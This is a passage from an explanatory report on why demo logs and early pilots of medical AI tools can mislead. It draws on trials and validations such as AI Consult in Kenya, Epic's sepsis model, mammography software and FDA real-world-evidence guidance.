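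Researchers can also start from the outcome and work backwards. According to Reiter, a study of Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 found 38 cases in which using a chatbot had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. These cases involved fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. Medical notes record what happened to the patient, which chat logs don't, but they mention a chatbot only if a clinician learned about it and wrote it down. They also don't show how many patients used a chatbot without harm, so the 0.1% isn't a rate of harm among users.

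### Questions from working physicians

Some AI tools give their answers to clinicians instead of patients. Matos and colleagues point out that the clinician then remains responsible for interpreting the output, whereas patients using a chatbot often have to judge for themselves whether its guidance is safe.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested tools of this kind on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, in one week of June 2026. Without knowing which system had written each answer, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost.

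| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence carried out the survey, though the authors have no affiliation with the company and fixed their statistical analysis in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

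The source of the questions may matter more for anyone relying on a demo log. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on a separate set of questions from a public benchmark. Feng and colleagues also discuss another study, which used questions that clinicians had put to an enterprise version of ChatGPT. In that study, general-purpose tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. The two studies also differ in their graders and scoring, so nobody can yet say how much of the reversal is due to the questions. But people tend to ask a product the questions they expect it to handle, so a company's own log may make its product look better than it is.

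The comparisons can't measure how many answers were wrong, because both answers in a pair may be good or both may be bad. Feng and colleagues also didn't follow any patients. They add that a high score from a physician reading at leisure may not reflect how useful an answer would be during a consultation.

### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

The best evidence here on patients themselves comes from a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious any problem is. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, studied 39,849 visits, comparing those where the clinician had the tool with those where the clinician didn't. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence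 says proceed carefully*, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. At 16 Penda clinics, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. Between April and July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis, emergency care and death.

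| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

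The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer, and patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

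The tool clearly improved the notes and may have slightly improved patients' health, but the trial can't confirm the health benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. They report no sign that the tool caused harm, but warn that this doesn't prove equal safety. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

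The trial also measured how often clinicians acted on the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool gave a red alert and rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of the 1,000 cases. Many of these must be cases where the clinician partly followed the advice. If trained professionals often don't fully follow good advice, a company shouldn't assume that patients will.

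Patients' opinions wouldn't have revealed any of this. Median satisfaction was 4 in both groups.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool but had no role in the study. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, cautions that the findings may not apply in richer countries where care is already good.

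Individual patients may still have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had missed the defect, the visit might not have counted as a failure in a 14-day follow-up.

### How demo visitors would change each step

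Visitors to a demo often aren't ill, lose nothing if the answer is wrong, and can leave whenever they like. The table sets out how these differences from patients might distort what a company sees in its logs. The directions of the distortions are inferences from the studies above, not measurements.

| Step | What differs about demo visitors | Likely effect on the demo's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
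| Giving the facts | With no real illness, they can invent a complete and tidy case | Too good |
| Giving the facts | With nothing at stake, they may not bother with details | Too bad |
| Answering follow-up questions | The impatient leave, so finished conversations come from cooperative people | Too good |
| Understanding the reply | They aren't in pain or afraid, and many are used to chatbots | Too good |
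| Acting on the reply | They have no treatment to change | Neither harm nor benefit, however good or bad the replies |

The effects on the first step could partly cancel out, and the company can't tell from its log which is larger. The participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues weren't ill either, and many still left out important facts.

The last row matters most for the medicines company, whose letter relied on the absence of reported injuries. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 of the 20,000 demo sessions came from people with a real need, and 0.2% of those, or four, contained a harmful answer. Suppose that half of such people follow the answer, that half of those who do are injured, and that one injured person in ten tells the company. The expected number of reports is

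$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

so the company would have about a 90% chance of receiving none. In 20,000 conversations at the clinic, where 95% of users have a real need, the same assistant would give about 38 harmful answers and injure nine or ten people.

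## Pilots that did and did not carry over

The medicines company can't yet compare its demo with use at the clinic, but researchers have measured how well several other developers' predictive tools performed after moving from good early results to everyday clinical use. These tools weren't chatbots, but their developers faced the same problem. The patients, settings or measurements behind the early claims differed from those in wider use.

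### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. Google developed a deep-learning system to read the photographs on the spot. In earlier tests, such systems had sensitivity and specificity above 90% for disease that needs a referral.

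Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 eye photographs (21%) because their quality was too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils and get clearer photographs. Slow internet connections caused queues. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if their eyes were healthy.

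The system's accuracy did carry over. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatens sight, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Its specificity was 95.4%, and theirs was similar. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because their photographs were unreadable.

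Google could have predicted the rejected photographs by running the system on every picture nurses took in an ordinary month, including the bad ones. But no analysis of photographs would have revealed the slow connections or the burden of a second trip. The medicines company's equivalent of a rejected photograph is a session in which the page froze or the assistant declined to answer. If the company leaves those sessions out of its 20,000, the remaining logs will cover only the part of the service that worked.

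### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

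*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, 183 hadn't already received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments.

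Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a correct prediction could reflect what a clinician already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

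Epic could probably have found much of this gap in its own data by recalculating the AUC without the scores that followed the first order for antibiotics. But data from three sites could not have shown how much the model's performance varies between hospitals. In one network of nine hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model.

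| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what others measured, and the new version beat the old one at all four sites. But a hospital still couldn't simply use another's settings. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

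The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour (last row of the table). In Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been too obviously ill to need an alert, but a hospital planning its staffing would want both figures.

The choice of what to count matters as much here as it did for harmful chatbot replies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version of the sepsis model has an AUC of 0.86 when each patient is counted once and 0.62 when each score is counted separately.

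### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. In an early study at a centre in Plano, Texas, radiologists read the mammograms of 12,860 women, first without the software and then with it. With it, they found 49 cancers instead of 41, according to CancerNetwork. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Brem, Baum and colleagues, 2003) estimated that CAD would raise radiologists' sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%.

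US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, up from less than 5% of all screening mammograms in 2001.

The benefit didn't appear in ordinary practice. When seven US facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, they found about as many cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before (4.15 before and 4.20 after), while biopsies rose by about 20%. Only 156 women screened with CAD at these facilities had cancer, so this comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

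*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup. The study did not assign CAD at random, so unmeasured differences between facilities may have hidden a small benefit, but they are unlikely to have hidden a 20% improvement.

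The design of the early studies gave reason for doubt. In Plano, radiologists kept whatever they had found in the first reading and then looked again at the marked areas, so CAD could only add to the number of cancers found. In everyday use, CAD can also lead radiologists to miss cancers, because they may come to rely on the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality if the software hadn't marked it. Brem and colleagues counted 80 of 123 missed cancers as found, assuming that radiologists would act on every useful mark.

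Calculating from the base rate (how common cancer is among the women screened) would also have helped. Without CAD, radiologists find 4 or 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% improvement means about one more. Lehman and colleagues estimated that radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Early studies that used selected mammograms with many more cancers than usual couldn't show how tiring that would be.

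### AI-supported screening in Sweden

More recent software has done much better. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

AI support helped radiologists detect 29% more cancers and reduced their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The early results held up as the trial grew. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, as the review *Augmentation or erosion* reports. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0.

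Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't necessarily help patients. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). That meets the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. It doesn't establish a decrease, although the university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%.

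The improvement over CAD may come from better software, a different way of using it, or both. Even the old software looked better when it was tested as a substitute for a second radiologist. In a trial with 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists, and it supported CAD as a possible alternative to the second reader. The same tool may therefore be able to replace a second radiologist even if it doesn't improve the first one's accuracy.

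A good result in Sweden also doesn't establish which settings the AI should use in another country. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the AI needed a new threshold.

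### Energy reports, contract teachers and flu searches

The US company Opower worked with utilities to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Each utility tested the letters in a randomised trial, so the estimate of savings at each site was sound. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even after Allcott used detailed household data to adjust for differences in characteristics.

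Allcott calls the cause site selection bias, which arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a programme are also the ones where it works unusually well or badly. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Utilities also began with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save. An analyst with only the first 10 trials could have noticed that these areas were unusual but couldn't have measured how much that mattered. The first clinics to try the medicines assistant will probably have keen staff and patients who are comfortable online, so even a perfect trial there could overstate how well it would work at the tenth clinic.

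In Kenya, charities had raised pupils' test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, and the government decided to do the same nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools to get a contract teacher from either a charity or the government. The charity's teachers raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had no measurable effect. The contracts were identical, and differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Delays and political opposition to the reform were more likely causes. No analysis of the charities' earlier data could have revealed this, because the government hadn't run any of those programmes. Similarly, a medicines company can't learn from a pilot supervised by its own staff how the service would run under a clinic's overworked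 receptionists.

Google Flu Trends is the closest of these cases to a demo log, since it also relied on what people typed into a free website. It used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and at one point were more than double the official figure. People search for flu because of news coverage as well as illness, and Google kept changing how it suggested search terms.

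The developers could have found this problem with little effort. The official figures arrived late, but projecting forward from three-week-old figures gave better estimates than Google's. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. The searches contained useful information, but estimates based on them needed regular correction against a count of real patients.

### Why rankings transfer better than rates

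Epic's new sepsis model beat the old one at every site, even though its alert scores and error rates varied widely. Pollet and McDermott (2026) provide broader evidence of this pattern in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*. They tested 12 methods for predicting events from hospital records, using two US datasets. For each dataset they used ten tasks that experts consider clinically meaningful, such as predicting death or organ failure, and ten that a computer generated by picking a random event and a random period.

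That gave four settings, and Pollet and McDermott ranked the methods by average AUC in each. Between any two settings, 76% to 92% of the pairs of methods came out in the same order, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The same method came first in all four settings, and the same three came last. Rankings on the random tasks also predicted rankings on the clinical ones. This supports using inexpensive, unrepresentative tests to compare methods.

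Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose version $v$ of a system has failure rate $r_{vs}$ at site $s$, and write

$$\log r_{vs} = a_v + d_s + e_{vs}$$

where $a_v$ depends on the version, $d_s$ on how hard the site's cases are, and $e_{vs}$ on how well that version happens to suit that site. When an analyst compares two versions at the same site, $d_s$ cancels. It doesn't cancel when the analyst carries one version's failure rate from one site to another.

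Suppose the medicines assistant's old version gives harmful answers in 0.08% of demo sessions and the new one in 0.04%, and that harmful answers are eight times as frequent at the clinic for both versions. The clinic's rates will then be 0.64% and 0.32%. The new version still gives harmful answers half as often as the old one, but its rate, which was within the clinic's limit of 0.05% in the demo, is more than six times that limit at the clinic.

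The ranking can still reverse because of $e_{vs}$, as in the earlier example where the new version was worse at dosing questions. If the gap between two versions varies across sites along a bell curve, and the average gap is twice the standard deviation, the order reverses at about 2% of sites. If the average gap is only a third of the standard deviation, the order reverses at about 37%. Versions with a small average gap are therefore hard to rank without data from the site itself, which may be why the WildChat forecasts often picked the wrong one of two OpenAI models.

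Pollet and McDermott also found that results on a single task reversed the average order of two methods more often on clinical tasks (about 16% of comparisons) than on random ones (about 10%). The choice of task therefore matters more for the problems hospitals care about. Pollet and McDermott consider clinically meaningful tasks essential for decisions about deployment.

Their result also applies to methods rather than finished products, because they trained every method afresh on each dataset, whereas a clinic usually buys an already trained system. Both datasets came from US hospitals and intensive care units, which are more alike than a public website and a clinic.

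Both versions also need to be tested at the same site. Epic's old model had an AUC of 0.84 at its best site, and the new model had 0.82 in Michigan, so someone who compared those two figures would have chosen the old model, which is the worse one.

The effect of introducing a system is harder to transfer than a ranking of two versions. Two versions of the medicines assistant would have the same patients, nurses and website, so most of the clinic's peculiarities would affect both. The effect of introducing the assistant depends on what people would do without it, just as CAD's value depended on whether the alternative was one radiologist or two.

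### How typical the famous cases are

These precedents aren't a random sample of pilots. Researchers and journalists are more interested in a tool that fails in hundreds of hospitals than in one that works as advertised. Pilots with poor early results are missing because few reach wide use.

The second kind of selection makes some disappointment likely even when nobody has made a mistake. Imagine many pilots of similar tools that reduce errors by 5% on average, where half of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the tools and half is luck. If one pilot reports a reduction of 25%, the best estimate of the tool's real effect in the same setting is

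$$5\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(25\% - 5\%) = 15\%$$

An analyst could make this correction before any wider use, given a record of how similar pilots had turned out.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer sample for one company. It collects 22 published tests that outsiders ran on Epic's prediction tools and compares the AUCs with Epic's own.

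| Epic's tool | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests | Number of outside studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

Three of the six tools stayed within 0.03 of Epic's figure, and the other three fell more than 0.1 below it. These results are much better than the sepsis model alone would suggest. But they are averages, and performance varied widely between sites. The deterioration tool's AUC ranged from 0.63 in one group of covid patients to 0.85 at one hospital, so a particular hospital can't predict its own results from a good average.

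Some of the losses may reflect which patients the outsiders studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients, and the index had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered adults over 65 in general, and the AUC was 0.82. It is easier to tell the dying from the healthy than to tell which of many seriously ill people will die first. The medicines company could see a similar drop if it reports how well the assistant separates urgent questions from idle ones. Demo visitors ask plenty of idle questions, so the task would be easier there than at a clinic where most questions come from people who are ill.

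*How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) is more systematic, but it covers development programmes rather than AI. It uses data from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, such as cash payments to poor families and deworming. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, one study's result correctly predicted the direction of the effect in another about 61% of the time. Predictions of the effect's size were typically off by about two and a half times the effect itself.

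Vivalt's 61% is less encouraging than Shadish and colleagues' observation that an effect's direction tends to hold even when its size varies. Many of the effects in Vivalt's data are small, which makes their direction easier to reverse, and villages in different countries may differ more than clinics in one city do. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular medical AI, but it is a reason not to rely on a single successful pilot.

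Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for study size, so the Kenyan teachers were not an isolated case. Knowing a programme's details and who ran it made the results noticeably more predictable. A clinic assessing a pilot should therefore ask who answered the flagged messages and whether those people will still be there after the launch.

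## What regulators ask of real-world data

A clinic can decide for itself how much a demo or pilot proves. But if the medicines assistant is legally a medical device, the company must also convince a regulator and have evidence for whatever it advertises. Most of the rules deal with patients and products already in use, so applying them to a public demo takes some interpretation.

### Intended use

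The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, explains in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a function built on a language model is a device if its intended use is medical, though the model itself is not. An assistant that tells patients whether to take a second blood pressure pill would probably qualify, but a page of general facts about the pill might not.

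Intended use also determines which evidence counts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), FDA judges a device by considering the people it is meant for and its conditions of use, including any that the company suggests in advertising. If the company tells the clinic that the assistant is ready for its patients, those patients arguably become part of the intended use, regardless of who visited the demo.

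If the demo carries a notice telling visitors not to act on the answers, those who obey it aren't using the assistant as the clinic's patients would, so their sessions are weak evidence about the intended use. Removing the notice creates a different problem, because a company that studies a device's safety or effectiveness in people often needs FDA's permission first, called an investigational device exemption. According to FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), a company probably doesn't need an exemption to study a marketed device in ordinary medical care, such as by analysing records that a hospital already has, but may need one if collecting the data would influence treatment. A demo that answers real questions about doses could influence treatment, so a company that hopes to use its demo as evidence should ask FDA before opening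 it.

### What counts as scientific evidence

A manufacturer may send FDA any evidence, but the agency relies only on what the Code of Federal Regulations calls "valid scientific evidence". This ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories by experts and reports of significant experience with a marketed device. Isolated case reports and "random experience" do not count as proof of safety or effectiveness, but FDA may still use them to identify a questionable device.

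The law therefore treats failures and clean records differently, as the statistics do. One confirmed harmful answer in a demo can count against the assistant, but trouble-free sessions, even thousands of them, can count in its favour only if someone turns them into a study that experts can evaluate. The provision for experience with a marketed device doesn't cover demos that took place before the product was on sale.

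The standard for effectiveness is stricter. A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population, and the evidence should consist mainly of well-controlled investigations. Under the U.S. Code, FDA can also accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient. A well-controlled investigation needs a stated objective, a method for selecting participants and a comparison, for example with existing treatment or past patients. The device must be standardised in its design and performance. An ordinary demo has no comparison group, and a developer who changes the model every few weeks hasn't tested a standardised device.

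### FDA's tests of relevance and reliability

FDA issued its current non-binding guidance on real-world evidence for devices on 18 December 2025, replacing a 2017 version. The guidance defines real-world data as routinely collected data about patients' health or the delivery of care, and real-world evidence as the clinical evidence from analysing such data. FDA's list of possible sources includes health records, insurance claims, registries, and data that patients or devices generate, but not public demos. Sessions with real patients might qualify as patient-generated data, but a student's invented question about warfarin provides almost no information about a patient's health.

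FDA asks whether the data are relevant to the particular regulatory decision and reliable enough to support it. The table applies FDA's main criteria to a typical log from the medicines demo.

| Criterion | What FDA looks for | The demo log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the device | Which device or version each person used | Passes if the log records the model version and its instructions |
| Outcomes | What happened to the people studied | Fails, because the log stops when the visitor leaves |
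| Other influences | Diagnoses, treatments, test results, demographics | Mostly fails, because it has only what visitors chose to type |
| Follow-up | Data on the same person over time and across places of care | Fails without accounts |
| Linkage | A predefined, private way to match people across data sources | Fails if visitors are anonymous |
| Timeliness | Data that reflect current clinical practice | Passes if the demo is recent and drug guidance hasn't changed |
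| Generalisability | A sample that represents the intended users in the US | Fails without confirmed patients |
| Collection | Consistent, documented procedures | Can pass, because a server records every session the same way |
| Completeness | Limits on missing data, set in advance | Probably fails for age, kidney function and other medicines |
| Sample size | Enough data for a precise answer | Depends on how many sessions came from people with a real need |
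| Traceability | A trail from the original record to the result | Can pass if the company documents every deletion |
| Patient protections | Privacy and ethics safeguards before the study starts | Depends on more than a box that visitors tick |

The log does best on the criteria that depend on good record-keeping and worst on those that depend on knowing who the visitors were and what happened to them. Better software can fix shortcomings in record-keeping, but to meet the other criteria the company has to recruit patients and follow them up.

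Even hospital records can miss outcomes. FDA's example is patients who travel to a specialist hospital for a procedure but go to a nearby one in an emergency, so the specialist hospital may never learn of the complication. A demo's logs have this gap for every visitor, because they don't show what happened after the conversation. FDA's concern with the US population also matters for a website open to the world, since someone in Delhi or Manchester may ask about a drug that American doctors rarely prescribe, or that comes in different doses where they live.

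FDA recommends that companies write a protocol before analysing data, even if the data already exist. For each item, they should write a conceptual definition, such as "harmful answer", and an operational one that specifies how to find it in the data. FDA warns that small changes to operational definitions can change the results substantially. Companies should also plan for the sessions their analysis will discard. In FDA's example, a tenth of the people in a dataset used the device, and the analyst matches each of them with one similar person who didn't, so about 89% of the non-users drop out.

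The guidance sets no score or pass mark, and it doesn't specify how much a sample may differ from the target population. If the sample proves unrepresentative, FDA asks companies to evaluate generalisability. This leaves room for the reweighting described earlier, but reweighting can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded.

### Signal, supporting evidence or main evidence

A demo log can prompt an investigation, support other evidence, or serve as the main evidence for a claim. The official texts treat these roles differently.

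The least controversial use of a log is to suggest what to study. The FDA lists generating hypotheses for a clinical study among the possible uses of real-world data. If a log shows that visitors to the demo often get wrong answers about kidney disease, the company can then test that weakness properly.

Real-world data can also support a clinical study, for example by helping to explain an adverse event or to show that a foreign study's participants resemble American patients. FDA allows companies to use such data as prior information in a Bayesian analysis, which combines earlier data with new results. The difficulty is deciding how much weight the earlier data deserve. Suppose physicians find no harmful answers in 3,000 conversations with the clinic's patients, nor in the 20,000 demo sessions. If each demo session counts as a fraction $a$ of a clinic conversation, a simple version of the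 analysis gives a 95% upper bound of about

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000 + 20{,}000\,a}$$

The bound is 0.013% with $a = 1$ and 0.1% with $a = 0$, while the clinic's limit is 0.05%. The claim succeeds if $a$ is at least 0.15. If only the tenth of demo visitors with a real need should count, the bound is 0.06% and the claim fails. The company can't tell from two sets of clean results which weight is right, so it should justify its choice before it counts the failures.

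FDA's guidance includes primary clinical evidence for marketing authorisation among the possible uses of real-world data, provided that the data are relevant and reliable enough for the decision. A typical demo log fails too many of the criteria above to serve as primary evidence. A log from a supervised service, which few people would call a demo, might meet them if the service had identified patients, a fixed version of the assistant and recorded outcomes.

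### What FDA is considering for generative AI

The guidance on real-world evidence covers all kinds of devices, from implants to software, but FDA has also been asking how it should treat AI in particular. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) describes FDA's September 2025 request for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. The agency asked how companies detect drift, a gradual change in performance or in the data a device receives.

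In August 2026 FDA went further with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It drew over 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. FDA emphasises that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects in future applications. The paper still suggests how FDA might treat an assistant like the one in the medicines demo.

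One idea is to grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. As Innolitics summarises the paper, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk. Telling users to talk to their doctor wouldn't make such advice count as less directive. The medicines assistant could get both kinds of question in one conversation, so a low average risk across the demo would not be very reassuring.

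FDA also proposes to test these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with standard exams and then in clinical settings. It would evaluate the product in the form that users will get, not the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists five possible kinds of clinical evidence, in order of rigour, from running the device on real patients' past messages to a prospective study. Demo sessions might be suitable for the first kind if they came from confirmed patients, rather than people who were just curious, and if the company reran the patients' questions on the clinic's version.

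The most contentious idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the product and one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, but the wide variation in performance between hospitals in the sepsis studies supports its argument.

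However, monitoring detects harm only after patients could have acted on a bad answer, and it may be slow. In the earlier invented example, the assistant gave about 38 harmful answers in 20,000 clinic conversations. If clinicians read a random 5% of those conversations, they would find about two harmful answers on average and would have a 15% chance of finding none. Monitoring is a better substitute for early evidence when errors are common and reversible than when they are rare and serious.

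FDA's own monitoring is also limited. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that regulators have no central way to track the performance of more than 1,600 authorised AI devices, and that FDA has just commissioned a system to do so.

There are few precedents for generative AI. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a tool from UpDoc that uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive, however, writes that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two may differ on what counts as such use, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's tool as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

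### Advertising

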